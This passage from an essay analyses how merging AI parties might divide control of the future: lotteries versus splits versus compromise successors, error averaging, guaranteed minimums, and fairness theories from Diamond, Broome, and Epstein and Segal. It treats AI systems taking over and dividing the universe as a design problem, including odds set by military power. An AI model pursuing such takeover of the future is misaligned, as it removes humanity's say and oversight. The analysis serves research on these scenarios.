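Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls values like those in the first row linear, meaning that each part of the universe adds its own value, whatever happens in the others. By the essay's estimate, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. An evaluator with linear values considers a tenth of the universe as good as a 10% chance of all of it.

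The second row fits an evaluator who wants one flourishing civilization and doesn't need the distant galaxies. For this evaluator, the lottery loses nine-tenths of the value, and a compromise function would do as well as the split. If we scale each party's utility so that its ideal world is worth 1, setting aside 5% for the ally adds 1 to the total and takes at most 0.05 from the other nine combined, provided their utilities are linear. The total is then well above 1, so the lottery fails the test for Pareto optimality and all ten parties could do better. An evaluator with an ally among the parties therefore has some protection, because the ally has good reason to hold out for a guarantee and the others would give up little by granting one.

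A small share is also worth more when its owner can trade. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny part of the world's wealth but could get most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money. If he had staked his money in a lottery and lost, he would have nothing to offer them.

In Forethought's model of easygoers, bodhisattvas and rivals, if there are 10,000 powerholders, the bodhisattvas get 43% of the distant galaxies on average, mostly because the easygoers don't want those galaxies. If the same 10,000 people drew lots for everything, the chance that a bodhisattva would win is 0.01%, no better than if one person chosen at random had seized power. The winner would almost certainly be an easygoer, who would leave the distant galaxies empty. But easygoers would have little reason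 to enter the draw, because they can get nearly all they want without gambling.

The lottery can be the better option for an evaluator who is more worried about one terrible party than hopeful about one good one. Suppose one of the ten would fill its territory with suffering. A split guarantees that a tenth of the universe will be terrible, while a lottery gives a 90% chance that none of it will be. If the harm is proportional to the territory, the two are equally bad in expectation. But Forethought describes views that add up good and bad things separately and limit how much each total can count. On one such view, a single star system's worth of bad things cancels more than half the value of a universe otherwise full of good ones. Someone who held this view would prefer the lottery, because suffering in a tenth of the universe would be almost as bad as suffering in all of it. Someone who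 thought a universal hell was far more than ten times as bad as a regional one would prefer the split.

### What averaging does to errors

A compromise function can correct mistakes that a lottery leaves in place. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the parties disagree about a single number, such as the percentage of a life's resources that should go to pleasure. The evaluator thinks the right number is t. Party i prefers aᵢ and has a probability wᵢ of winning the draw. Let ā be the average of the parties' numbers, weighted by those probabilities. Each party's error has two parts:

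aᵢ − t = (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − t).

Now square both sides and take the weighted average over the parties. The cross term is 2(ā − t) times the average of (aᵢ − ā), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. That leaves

Σwᵢ(aᵢ − t)² = (ā − t)² + Σwᵢ(aᵢ − ā)².

The expected squared error of a party drawn at random equals the squared error of the parties' average plus the spread among them. A lottery therefore has a larger expected squared error than the average unless the parties agree.

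Suppose the evaluator wants 50% and two equal parties want 60% and 80%. Their average is 70%, which has a squared error of 20² = 400. A fair coin gives an error of either 10 or 30, so the expected squared error is (100 + 900)/2 = 500. The extra 100 is the spread, since each party is 10 points from the average and 10² = 100. A split also has a mean squared error of 500, because half of all lives would have an error of 10 and the other half an error of 30. A compromise function gets 400 if it yields the average, as it does for parties with logarithmic utilities.

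Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls the identity the *diversity prediction theorem* and writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". In machine learning it is called the *ambiguity decomposition*, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. It helps explain why the averaged output of several models tends to beat the models' separate outputs. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof with unequal weights, the version that fits a draw with unequal odds. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to many other measures of error.

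The gain from averaging can be large if the parties make different mistakes. Take ten parties whose errors consist of a bias of 0.5 that they all share and an independent deviation with a variance of 1. The expected squared errors are

- for a randomly drawn party: 0.5² + 1 = 1.25
- for the average of all ten: 0.5² + 1/10 = 0.35.

The shared bias contributes 0.25 to both figures. Adding more parties would bring the average's error closer to 0.25 but never below it.

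Page's slides give a more general formula for parties whose deviations are related. If B is the shared bias, Var the variance of each party's deviation and Cov the covariance between two parties' deviations, the average of n parties has an expected squared error of

B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n)·Cov.

If the covariance is 0.5, the average of the ten parties has an error of 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.80. A randomly drawn party still has 1.25, so the advantage of averaging has fallen by half.

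More diversity among the parties doesn't always help. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the more diverse of two groups has the more accurate average only if the members of both groups are equally wrong on average. Adding a party with extreme values increases diversity, but it may increase the members' average error by more.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the average beats most of the parties. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that, in real forecasts, the crowd's average beat most individual forecasters less than 70% of the time, so a forecaster picked at random has a fair chance of doing better. One reason may be that a few very large errors can distort an average. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that experts' errors seem to include many extreme ones, and that averages of simulated errors with this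 property may never converge. Suppose nine of our parties have exactly the right values and the tenth is off by 10. The average is off by 1, while a lottery has a 90% chance of picking exactly the right values. The average still has the lower expected squared error, 1 against 10, but an evaluator who couldn't tolerate an error of 1 would choose the lottery.

### When any error is ruinous

Whether squared error is the right measure matters more here than in forecasting. Squaring penalizes each further unit of error more than the last, which makes it a convex measure. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* shows that the average does better in expectation than a random pick on any strictly convex measure. *[SEQ RERUN] The Error of Crowds* summarizes a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky objected that this advantage exists only because of the convexity.

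Value fragility, which Yudkowsky also defends, gives the cost of errors nearly the opposite shape. The first small error loses almost everything, so later ones have little left to lose. To model this, suppose the evaluator gets full value if the error is at most 0.1 in either direction and nothing otherwise. Keep the ten parties with independent deviations of variance 1, and let those deviations follow a bell curve. The chance of full value then depends on the shared bias:

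| Shared bias | Random party | Average of ten parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.2% |

When the parties share no bias, a successor that averages their values is about three times as likely to be good enough as one controlled by the lottery's winner. At a shared bias of 0.5, the two are almost equally likely to be good enough, although the average still has a far lower expected squared error. At a bias of 1, the lottery does much better, because a single party with an unusual deviation may escape the shared mistake, while an average of ten parties almost never does.

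The loss from giving up averaging is greatest if values are only moderately fragile and the parties' mistakes are independent. If values are extremely fragile and the parties share a serious mistake, all the options are poor, and the lottery may be the best of them.

### Goods that one party overlooks

A successor with one party's goal leaves out whatever that party doesn't care about. Suppose Alice cares only about bliss and Bob only about wisdom, while the evaluator thinks both matter. The evaluator's loss depends on whether the two goods have to occur together. The last column of the table shows a world in which every being is both blissful and wise, with resources divided equally between bliss and wisdom.

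| What the evaluator wants | Split | Lottery | Both goods in every being |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible of either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal amounts of both, anywhere in the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal amounts of both in the same lives | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(In the last two rows, the score is 2√(xy), where x and y are the fractions of resources devoted to each good. The second row applies it to the universe as a whole and the third to each life.)

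The lottery is worse than the split only in the second row. In the third row, the split also fails because Alice's half contains blissful fools and Bob's contains miserable sages, while this evaluator benefits only from a deal that combines the goods.

Alice and Bob will agree to such a deal if combining the goods takes few enough extra resources. Suppose a being that is both blissful and wise takes c times the resources of a being with only one of these qualities. A universe full of such beings gives each party 1/c of its ideal, while a fair coin toss gives each half in expectation, so both prefer the combination when c is below 2. At c = 1.2, each gets 0.83 instead of 0.5. At c = 2.5, each would get only 0.4, so they toss the coin, although the evaluator in the third row would have preferred 40% as many complete beings to none.

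In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives an example where goals can be combined with little loss. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. They could keep the large, majestic animals, remove many of the insects, and build some robot animals that don't suffer. In this illustration, the deal is worth 60 to each side on a scale from 0 to 100, while an even chance of total control is worth 50. An evaluator who cares about both wildlife and suffering would also be glad they reached it.

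The gains could be much larger if value depends on many factors. Forethought models the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034. A lottery among parties whose worlds vary like this would be one draw from that distribution. A split between ten of them would contain ten such worlds and have the same average. But if a compromise could give each factor the best score that any of the ten parties would have given it, the expected value would be (10/11)⁵, or about 0.62, because the expected best of ten random scores is 10/11. This is the most hopeful case, since it assumes that the factors never compete for resources.

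A lottery can also remove something that every party values a little. The 1,000 agents who preferred monuments to themselves all gained by funding the relief of suffering, one of Forethought's moral public goods. A lottery winner who owns everything would never fund relief, because each unit spent on monuments is worth a hundred times as much to it as a unit spent on relief.

Agents who understood this wouldn't draw lots, because the compromise is better for all of them. A lottery best suits parties with nothing worthwhile to combine. Oddly, these parties may have similar interests. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie would gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods. If Annie and Bob drew lots, an evaluator who believed in neither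 god would hardly mind who won.

### Checks and correction

Once a successor has taken over, nobody can refuse it anything. The AI that promotes smiles could then replace a town with plastic faces without anyone's consent, and there would be no court to hear an objection.

Merging causes this loss even when the successor has a compromise function, because that successor has no rivals either. But a compromise function includes the objections the parties had when they built it. If one party cared about towns, its utility function is part of the sum, and the successor will treat the loss of a town as bad. A successor with only the winner's goal will do so only if the winner did. A split preserves the other agents, but each controls its own territory, so they could protect a town in the smile-promoting AI's territory only if they had kept some right to interfere there.

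All mergers also make it harder to notice mistakes. Suppose each of ten independent agents has a 20% chance of noticing a particular moral error. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single successor that is no more perceptive than each of them has only a 20% chance. Yudkowsky's post distinguishes arguing from averaging, and this applies to a compromise function too. The function can average the views the parties held when they merged, but it doesn't reproduce the arguments they might have had afterwards. With a split, the parties can keep arguing, although whoever notices the error may be unable to correct it in someone else's territory.

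A cautious winner could preserve part of this benefit. Suppose a successor would waste the whole universe by acting on its present values, but has a 50% chance of discovering its mistake if it waits. If it uses 10% of its resources now and saves the rest while it thinks, the expected waste falls from 100% to 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%. It could also keep records of the losing parties' goals, or run some of those parties as advisers. But it has to think its values might be wrong. A paperclip maximizer that fully understands what humans care about hasn't made a mistake by its own standards, and more thinking would only help it make more paperclips.

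A winner with several conflicting values would give up less when it took power. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that someone unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament where each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates can propose new options, trade votes and agree on compromises before voting by the proportional lottery that Ngo borrowed for his coalitions.

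Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives a 40% probability to the theory that only human welfare matters, which favors the pork pie. She divides the rest among three theories that forbid the pie. If she followed her favorite theory, as a ruthless successor would, she would order the pie. In a parliament, the delegates for human welfare have little at stake, since the pie is only slightly more enjoyable. They could trade their votes on dinner for support on something that matters more to them, and Kira might then order the lentil curry, which harms neither pigs nor clams.

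A successor that made decisions this way would still bargain on behalf of every value the winner took seriously. A lottery among humans, most of whom care about many things, would therefore remove less bargaining than a lottery among AIs with one goal each. But such a parliament represents only values to which the winner gives some credence. If the winner gave no credence to the idea that animals matter, no delegate would represent animals, even if every losing party had cared about them.

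### A guaranteed minimum

The parties could agree before the draw that every loser will keep a small share. With ten parties and a guaranteed share g for each, the winner ends up with 1 − 9g. The ally's expected share is

0.9 × g + 0.1 × (1 − 9g) = 0.1,

whatever the size of the guarantee. So parties with linear utilities would lose nothing by agreeing to it, apart from any cost of enforcing it. For the evaluator who needs only 5% of the universe, a guarantee of 5% raises the expected value from 0.1 to 1.

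Parties that need at least 60% can accept only a smaller guarantee. If each of the nine losers gets 4%, the winner keeps 64% and can still reach its target. At 5% each, the winner keeps only 55%, so the lottery is worthless to all of them. The limit is 40%/9, or about 4.4%. With only two parties, as in Dai's example of paperclips and staples, the winner could in principle leave up to 40% of the universe to someone else and still reach 60%, but it would probably want those resources too, to make sure of reaching its target.

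The guarantee can be tiny for easily satisfied parties. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that is nearly neutral about gambles of $1,000 but very cautious about larger ones. That AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $3.94 million to a 50% chance of owning the whole universe. Receiving the money for certain would give it about 98% of the utility of owning everything. A Forethought essay makes a similar point about moral views. Humanity could achieve a nearly ideal future by the standards of some views with very few resources, and the essay recommends doing so.

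Making the guarantee last is difficult. A successor that cares only about paperclips will take back the losers' land as soon as it can. The losers could keep weapons to defend themselves, but they could also use those weapons to contest the result of the draw. It would be safer to build the guarantee into the successor, so that it pursues the winner's goal in most of the universe and the losers' goals in the territory set aside for them. Both sides could check this through secure joint construction.

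### Limits on any winner

The parties could also forbid certain things no matter who wins. Suppose each of ten equal parties would use some cruel but efficient method if it won, and giving up the method would lower the winner's payoff from 1, its ideal, to 0.95. Each party also mildly dislikes others using the method, which lowers its payoff by 0.02 when another party wins. Without a ban, each party expects 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.082. With a ban, it expects 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so all ten prefer the ban.

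If N equal parties would each lose c from obeying a ban and h from a rival's use of the method, they gain from the ban whenever c is less than (N − 1)h. With many parties, a slight dislike of a rival's use is enough, because each party is much more likely to live under a rival than to win. This is one way a lottery encourages restraint, because a party that was sure of winning would have no selfish reason to accept any limits.

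Such bans protect an outside evaluator only from things that the parties dislike. The paperclip and staple AIs wouldn't forbid cruelty, since neither cares about it. Bans can also do harm. Forethought warns that a majority could prohibit goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. If nine parties found a strange new kind of mind distasteful, they might forbid every winner to create it, including the one party that had recognized its worth.

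### Separate draws for many regions

The parties could divide the universe into equal regions and hold a separate draw for each, instead of one draw for everything. If the ally has a 10% chance in each draw, it will win a tenth of the regions on average, however many there are. Its chance of winning none is 0.9 raised to the number of regions.

| Number of regions | Chance that the ally wins none | Chance that it gets at least 5% | Chance that it gets at least 60% |
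|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.015% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 98% | practically zero |

With 100 regions the result is close to a split. The evaluator who needs only 5% of the universe is almost certain to be satisfied. One who wants two different goods anywhere in the universe is very likely to get both, as long as some party wants each one. But because each region still has only one party's values, an evaluator who needs the goods to occur together gains nothing, and errors don't average out.

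Parties with linear utilities would not object to separate draws, since each expects a tenth of the universe either way. Parties with diminishing returns would prefer many draws.

Parties with thresholds would object strongly to a separate lottery for each of many regions. Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs toss a fair coin for each region, and whichever gets at least 60% of the universe reaches its goal. With a single region, each has a 50% chance. With ten regions, each has about a 38% chance of winning six or more. With 100, the chance of winning 60 or more is under 3%. If each would have a 30% chance of winning a war, they would accept ten regions but would rather fight than accept 100.

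Separate draws may also bring back the danger that the merger was meant to remove, because giving each region its own successor would create many agents again, and some of them may attack their neighbors. Tomasik considers how factions could share space before they send the first probes. They could assign each faction its own regions, or agree on one compromise design and spread it everywhere. Tomasik notes that the second plan gives no one a reason to colonize more than a fair share. Policing the first plan would be slow, since a message and a reply can take 110 million years to cross a large cluster of galaxies. The parties could avoid the problem by building one successor that applies a different goal in each region, but they would have to trust it to keep those goals for billions of years.

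### Losses outside the deal

None of these repairs will happen just because an outsider would benefit, since the test for whether a lottery is optimal uses only the parties' utilities. If Alice and Bob have linear utilities and no efficient way to combine bliss and wisdom, a split and a fair coin are equally good for both of them. But an evaluator who wants some of each good gets full value from the split and none from the coin. The parties could still choose the coin without making a bargaining mistake.

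Since Alice and Bob are indifferent between the lottery and the split, even a small payment from an outsider should be enough to make them choose the split. The same payment wouldn't persuade parties with thresholds, because a split would leave them with no chance of success.

A compromise function with no random draw can be just as one-sided as a lottery, as it was for paperclips and staples. Suppose the ten parties have linear utilities and build a successor that gives them equal weight. If the ally's goods take 1% more resources to make than those of its most efficient rival, the ally gets nothing. A lottery would give it a 10% chance of everything, and separate draws for 100 regions would probably give it about a tenth of the universe.

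## The case that an equal chance is fair

Many people would call a lottery over who controls the successor fair if both sides had the same chance of winning, even though the loser gets nothing. Economists and philosophers have argued about the fairness of equal chances since the 1960s, mostly with examples from hospitals and families.

### One kidney and two patients

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem that a rational group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* presents the objection with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it.

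| | Give it to patient 1 | Give it to patient 2 | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1's expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patient 2's expected utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planner who maximizes the sum has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better, because it gives both patients a fair chance. Segal finds the same idea in Euripides. When Clytemnestra learns that Agamemnon plans to sacrifice their daughter so the Greeks can sail to Troy, she tells him the Greeks should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die.

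A draw also keeps out prejudice. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a sailor named Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because no other method guards against "partiality and oppression".

Harsanyi rejected these arguments. He argued that a toss doesn't make the patients equal, since one of them still gets the kidney and the other doesn't. He also said it doesn't relieve the planner of responsibility, because nobody has to follow its result. Finally, he asked why an official lottery should be any fairer than the "great biological lottery" that had already given people different bodies and talents.

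Epstein and Segal agree that a natural lottery can sometimes be enough. Suppose surgeons could swap organs between people at no risk or cost. When someone's kidneys failed, society could do nothing, or it could pick a healthy person at random and force the two to swap kidneys. A utilitarian planner would be indifferent between these policies. Epstein and Segal think the forced swap is worse, because a natural lottery has already taken place and the two people no longer have equal rights to the healthy kidneys.

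Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, takes Harsanyi's side with a different argument. If a device has the winner's name printed on it, an impartial planner doesn't care whether the name is Ann or Bob, so covering the name should make no difference. A coin is much the same, because the way it leaves the hand determines how it will land. On this view, tossing it only gives Ann and Bob the illusion that either of them could win. Fleurbaey accepts that a toss is better than choosing Ann because she is the niece of the king's butler. This suggests that a toss is valuable because it prevents favoritism, and that an impartial planner could do without it.

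Defenders of the toss can answer that a chance is real if nobody could have predicted the result. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann 2022) defines objective chance by the best evidence that anyone has or could have. By that definition, a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads before the toss. It no longer has that chance once it lies under a cup, because anybody could look, and the same is true of Fleurbaey's covered name.

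### What a preference for the toss requires

A planner who thinks it equally good for either patient to get the kidney, but prefers the toss to either outcome, violates the independence axiom, just as the paperclip and staple AIs did as a pair. If the planner also favors options that give each person better prospects, the preference for the toss holds under a simple condition.

Suppose $100 will go to either Ann or Bob, and each considers a half chance of winning it as good as a guaranteed $45. Suppose also that the planner considers giving $100 to one of them and nothing to the other only as good as giving both $35. Tossing a coin for the money is as good for each of them as $45, so the planner prefers the toss to giving Ann the money. If the planner considered the unequal outcome as good as giving both $48, the toss would be worse than giving Ann the money. So the planner prefers the toss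 only if the planner is more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk. In Harsanyi's theory the two aversions are always equal.

Epstein and Segal build a theory for planners who prefer the toss. Individuals still maximize expected utility, but two weaker conditions replace the independence axiom for the planner. If the planner is indifferent between two options, a draw that favors one of them by two to one must be as good as a draw that favors the other by two to one. And if some people prefer one of these options while others prefer the other, a fair toss must be better than either. With some standard assumptions, these conditions imply that the planner's ranking follows a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example for two people is

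W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. With A = 0.5, giving the kidney to one patient outright scores 0.5, a draw with odds of 90 to 10 scores 0.59, and a fair toss scores 0.75. As A approaches 1, the ranking approaches Harsanyi's. With A = 0, it is the same as ranking by the product of the two expected utilities, as Garrabrant proposed for the couple who might move to California.

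The condition about fair tosses applies only if the planner is indifferent about who wins, but a toss can be better under the formula in other cases too. If A is still 0.5 and the second patient would get 0.9 from the kidney instead of 1, a fair toss scores 0.68, which is more than the 0.5 from giving the kidney to the first patient outright. If the second patient would get only 0.3, the toss scores 0.29, so the planner should give the kidney to the first.

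A much milder concern for fairness than Diamond's can violate the independence axiom. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, imagine a person who would rather have 8 while somebody else gets 5 than have 7 each. Suppose a coin toss will give this person 1,000 and the other nothing on heads, and the person must choose between the first two outcomes for tails. Many people would then choose 7 each, because they would already do so well on heads. This change in preference violates the axiom. Fudenberg and Levine found that five leading economic models of fairness can't account for it when economists extend them to lotteries in the usual way, by taking expected utilities. Other extensions can, but if they also respect each person's own attitude to risk, they can't account for any concern about inequality after the draw.

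A more recent proposal still has the planner add up individual good, but changes the theory of what is good for each individual. In expected utility theory, a half chance of a kidney is worth half as much as a kidney. But a chance might be a good in itself, with the first few percentage points worth more than the last few. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and a half chance is worth 0.6, the toss has a total of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright, so even a utilitarian should prefer the toss. The assumption has some independent support, because it also explains why people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones.

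Not every departure from expected utility has this effect. In the best-known alternative, people who are averse to risk give a chance less than its proportional weight. If each patient values a half chance of a kidney at a quarter of a kidney, the toss is worth only half a kidney in total, and the planner should avoid it. The proposal also doesn't help with the AIs in Dai's example, because each maximizes expected utility and so values a half chance of success at exactly half of success. Anyone defending the toss this way would have to say that having a chance is good for a paperclip maximizer whether or not it cares about chances.

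### Broome on equal claims

The philosopher John Broome explains the value of a lottery without saying that a chance is worth having. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory and defends it against common misreadings. On this theory, a person has a *claim* to a good when the reason to give it to them is a duty owed to them. A sick child has a claim to its parents' care, but a stranger who would enjoy their company has no claim to it. Fairness concerns only how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another, and it requires us to satisfy them in proportion to their strength.

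It follows that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. A doctor should not do this, because saving a life matters more than perfect fairness. A lottery is then the second-best option for fairness, because it gives the patients an equal chance even though only one of them gets the kidney.

Broome calls a chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of a claim. Critics take this to mean that each patient in a lottery for a kidney receives something like a share in it, and they object that a chance of a kidney does nothing for somebody who dies without one. Piller replies that the lottery partly satisfies the demand for fairness, not the patients' claims, so Broome's argument does not require chances to have any value in themselves.

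People sometimes choose perfect fairness over a benefit. Piller mentions children who would rather give up a family outing than see a sibling win the toss, and rival states that would rather a prestigious project went to neither of them. The even split was a similar option for the paperclip and staple AIs. It treats them equally but leaves both below the 60% they need. If they have equal claims, the even split is fairer than the coin toss by Broome's standard, and the reason to toss the coin is that it lets one of them succeed.

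When claims are unequal, Broome recommends a lottery with odds in proportion to their strength. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible. If a medicine could save either one person's life or another's little finger, he argues, nobody should accept even a one-in-a-thousand risk that it goes to the finger. Piller answers that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in this case. Satisfying the far weaker claim would be very unfair, so it can be fairer to satisfy the stronger one outright. A lottery makes more sense when the claims are nearly equal, because then even the weaker claimant has a good case for a chance.

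### The second toss

A parent has one treat and two children, and strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. The economist Mark Machina made this version of Diamond's example well known. Suppose the daughter wins. Her brother can point out that the parent preferred a toss to simply giving her the treat, and ask for another toss. If the parent's preferences haven't changed, the parent has to agree, and has to agree again after every later toss, so neither child ever gets the treat.

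The economist Peter Hammond turned this difficulty into a defense of Harsanyi. As Fleurbaey summarizes the argument, a planner should carry out the plans it makes and base its decisions only on what can still happen, but a planner who prefers the toss can't do both.

Epstein and Segal drop the requirement that only the future counts. The parent can then tell the son that he has already had his chance, and that the children no longer have equal rights to the treat. In Epstein and Segal's theory, a planner's preferences after a draw depend on what each person might have won. The loser would have had better prospects if the draw had gone the other way, so the planner now gives the loser's interests less weight, by just enough to keep to the original plan.

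In one of their examples, a planner allocates one indivisible unit of health and two divisible units of money between two people. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The planner ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7.

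After the toss, the winner has health worth 10 and the loser has none. If the planner then applies the same formula and ignores the toss, it will give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. Both people can predict this before the toss, so each expects only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5.

The example also illustrates a recent objection to *ex ante prioritarianism*, the view that a planner should calculate each person's expected well-being and give extra weight to those for whom it is lower. Ranking by the product is one form of this view, since it is equivalent to ranking by the sum of the logarithms of people's expectations. A planner who applies the view afresh at each step can make a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expectations, here from 7 to 6.5. This is awkward for the view's defenders, who usually object that the rival view, which gives extra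 weight to people who are badly off after the draw, lowers everyone's expectations.

The planner can avoid the loss by sticking to the original plan, as Epstein and Segal recommend. But it then has to give a unit of money to the healthy winner while knowing that the other person is far worse off, which seems contrary to giving priority to the worse off. The planner also needs a starting point from which to count people's chances. The moment before the toss is convenient, but one could also start from their births or from the beginning of time, when it was uncertain whether they would exist.

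Merging AIs can deal with the second toss more easily than parents can. They can count chances from the moment they agree on the odds, and the loser has shut down before anyone learns the result, so it can't ask for another toss. The starting point still matters for fairness. If one AI had seized half of the other's factories the day before the agreement, counting chances from the agreement would ignore the theft.

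### Is control over the future like a kidney?

Spiekermann lists conditions for using a lottery. There must be too little of the good to satisfy everyone's claims, and no acceptable way to divide it. People's chances must be proportional to their claims, and fairness must matter more than any reason to distribute the good another way. Diamond's kidney example meets all of these conditions.

Control over the future is usually easier to divide than a kidney. The AIs can split the universe, or build a successor that pursues a different goal in each region. AIs with diminishing returns would do better to divide the universe than to draw lots. The universe is as indivisible in practice as a kidney only for parties with thresholds, like the paperclip and staple AIs.

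Risk-neutral AIs value a split and a fair coin toss equally. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that the fairness of a lottery should count only after we have made the outcome as fair as we can. On that view, AIs with equal claims should split the universe. Broome would weigh the fairness of the lottery against the fairness of the outcome, but he should reach the same conclusion here, because the split is fairer and leaves neither AI worse off in expectation.

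It is harder to show that the parties have equal claims. Broome lists needs, rights such as property rights, and debts of gratitude among the sources of claims. A patient who needs a kidney to live has a claim based on need. An AI that wants the universe made into paperclips may have a right to factories it acquired honestly, but it's difficult to see who would have a duty to give it the distant galaxies. If neither AI has a claim, a fair coin treats them alike, but Broome's theory gives no reason to toss it.

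The AIs' agreement could supply a reason, since they choose the procedure and the patients in these examples don't. Once the AIs have agreed to a draw, each arguably has a claim that the other accept the result. But agreeing to toss a coin for something that belongs to someone else doesn't give either party a claim to it.

The draw may ignore other people's claims. If billions of humans will live under the successor, and each has some claim to a say in the future, then giving two AIs a 50% chance each leaves no chance for people who should have one. The LessWrong proposal would give every person their own AI and let one chosen at random take over. This comes closer to Broome's standard because everyone alive would have an equal chance, though future people and animals would still have none.

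Fairness is also less clearly the priority here than in the kidney case. The choice between two similar patients matters mainly to them and their families, and a doctor can reasonably regard the outcomes as equally good. But the choice of a successor affects everyone, and one candidate may be far worse than the other. If one AI would create a flourishing civilization and the other vast suffering, treating the AIs fairly is a poor reason to give the second an equal chance.

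### Odds that follow military power

When AIs bargain over the odds in the lottery, the stronger one gets the better chance. In one example, the AI with a larger army got a 65% chance.

By Epstein and Segal's measure, moderately unequal odds are only slightly worse than equal ones. A fair coin improves on giving one side control outright. Under the two-person formula above, a draw that one side wins with probability p achieves 4p(1 − p) of that improvement, whatever the value of A. This fraction is 0.91 when p is 65% and 0.36 when p is 90%. But the formula doesn't account for how the odds were set, so a 65% chance would score the same even if an AI had obtained it through threats.

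*The equality of lotteries* (Saunders 2008) argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. Saunders was writing about school places in Brighton and Hove, where an auction would have favored rich parents. Basing the odds on power would bring back this kind of influence, with weapons giving the advantage instead of money.

A strong AI could use Harsanyi's point about nature to reply that history was already a lottery, which happened to give it the larger army. But Saunders thinks an artificial lottery can be preferable to a natural one if we suspect the natural one was biased, and an AI that built its army to get better odds has deliberately biased the natural lottery.

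Power-based odds could still be fair if each side's power happened to match its claim. Suppose the AIs represent two countries, one with 65 million citizens and the other with 35 million, and the size of each army is proportional to the country's population. Odds based on military power would then be 65 to 35, the same as if every citizen had one ticket. If the larger army came from richer mines instead, the odds would be the same, but this justification would not apply.

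Strong parties can often accept fair odds without doing worse than they would in a war. In all four rows of the earlier table of military preparations, both AIs would have accepted a 50% chance. An AI would reject an even lottery only if it expected to win a war more than half the time. Its rival may then sensibly accept worse odds rather than fight, but the rival's consent doesn't make those odds fair.

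Spiekermann adds a test of the draw itself. Whoever chooses the procedure should be able to tell the loser truthfully, "you could easily have won". By "easily" he means that a small change would have reversed the result, so a draw with unequal odds can still pass. The draw in which each AI secretly picks a number passes, because a different number from either AI could have changed the winner. The deal that gave everything to the agent with the cheaper cakes fails if one kind of cake was bound to cost more, even though neither agent knew which. Broome likewise thinks a candidate can complain if winning was "never on the cards". The people the AIs left out of the draw could make the same complaint.

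## The objection that a fair chance leaves an unfair world

A lottery over successors leaves one party with everything and the other with nothing, even when the odds are equal. People who take the *ex post* view of fairness judge an arrangement by how everyone ends up, so they count this inequality against the lottery.

### Three prospects with the same chances

Suppose total control is worth 1 to a party and having nothing is worth 0. The table compares a coin flip for total control with two alternatives that have the same expected value for each party.

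| Arrangement | Utilities if heads | Utilities if tails | Each party's expected utility | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for everything | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A sure half each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip in which both win or both lose | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Parties with opposed goals could rarely arrange the last prospect exactly, since they can't both own the universe. A successor with a very good compromise function but a serious risk of breaking down would come close to it.

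A measure computed from the parties' expected utilities is the same for all three arrangements. The sum is 1 and the product is 0.25 in each case. Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula, which ranks a fair toss above an outright gift, also gives all three the same value.

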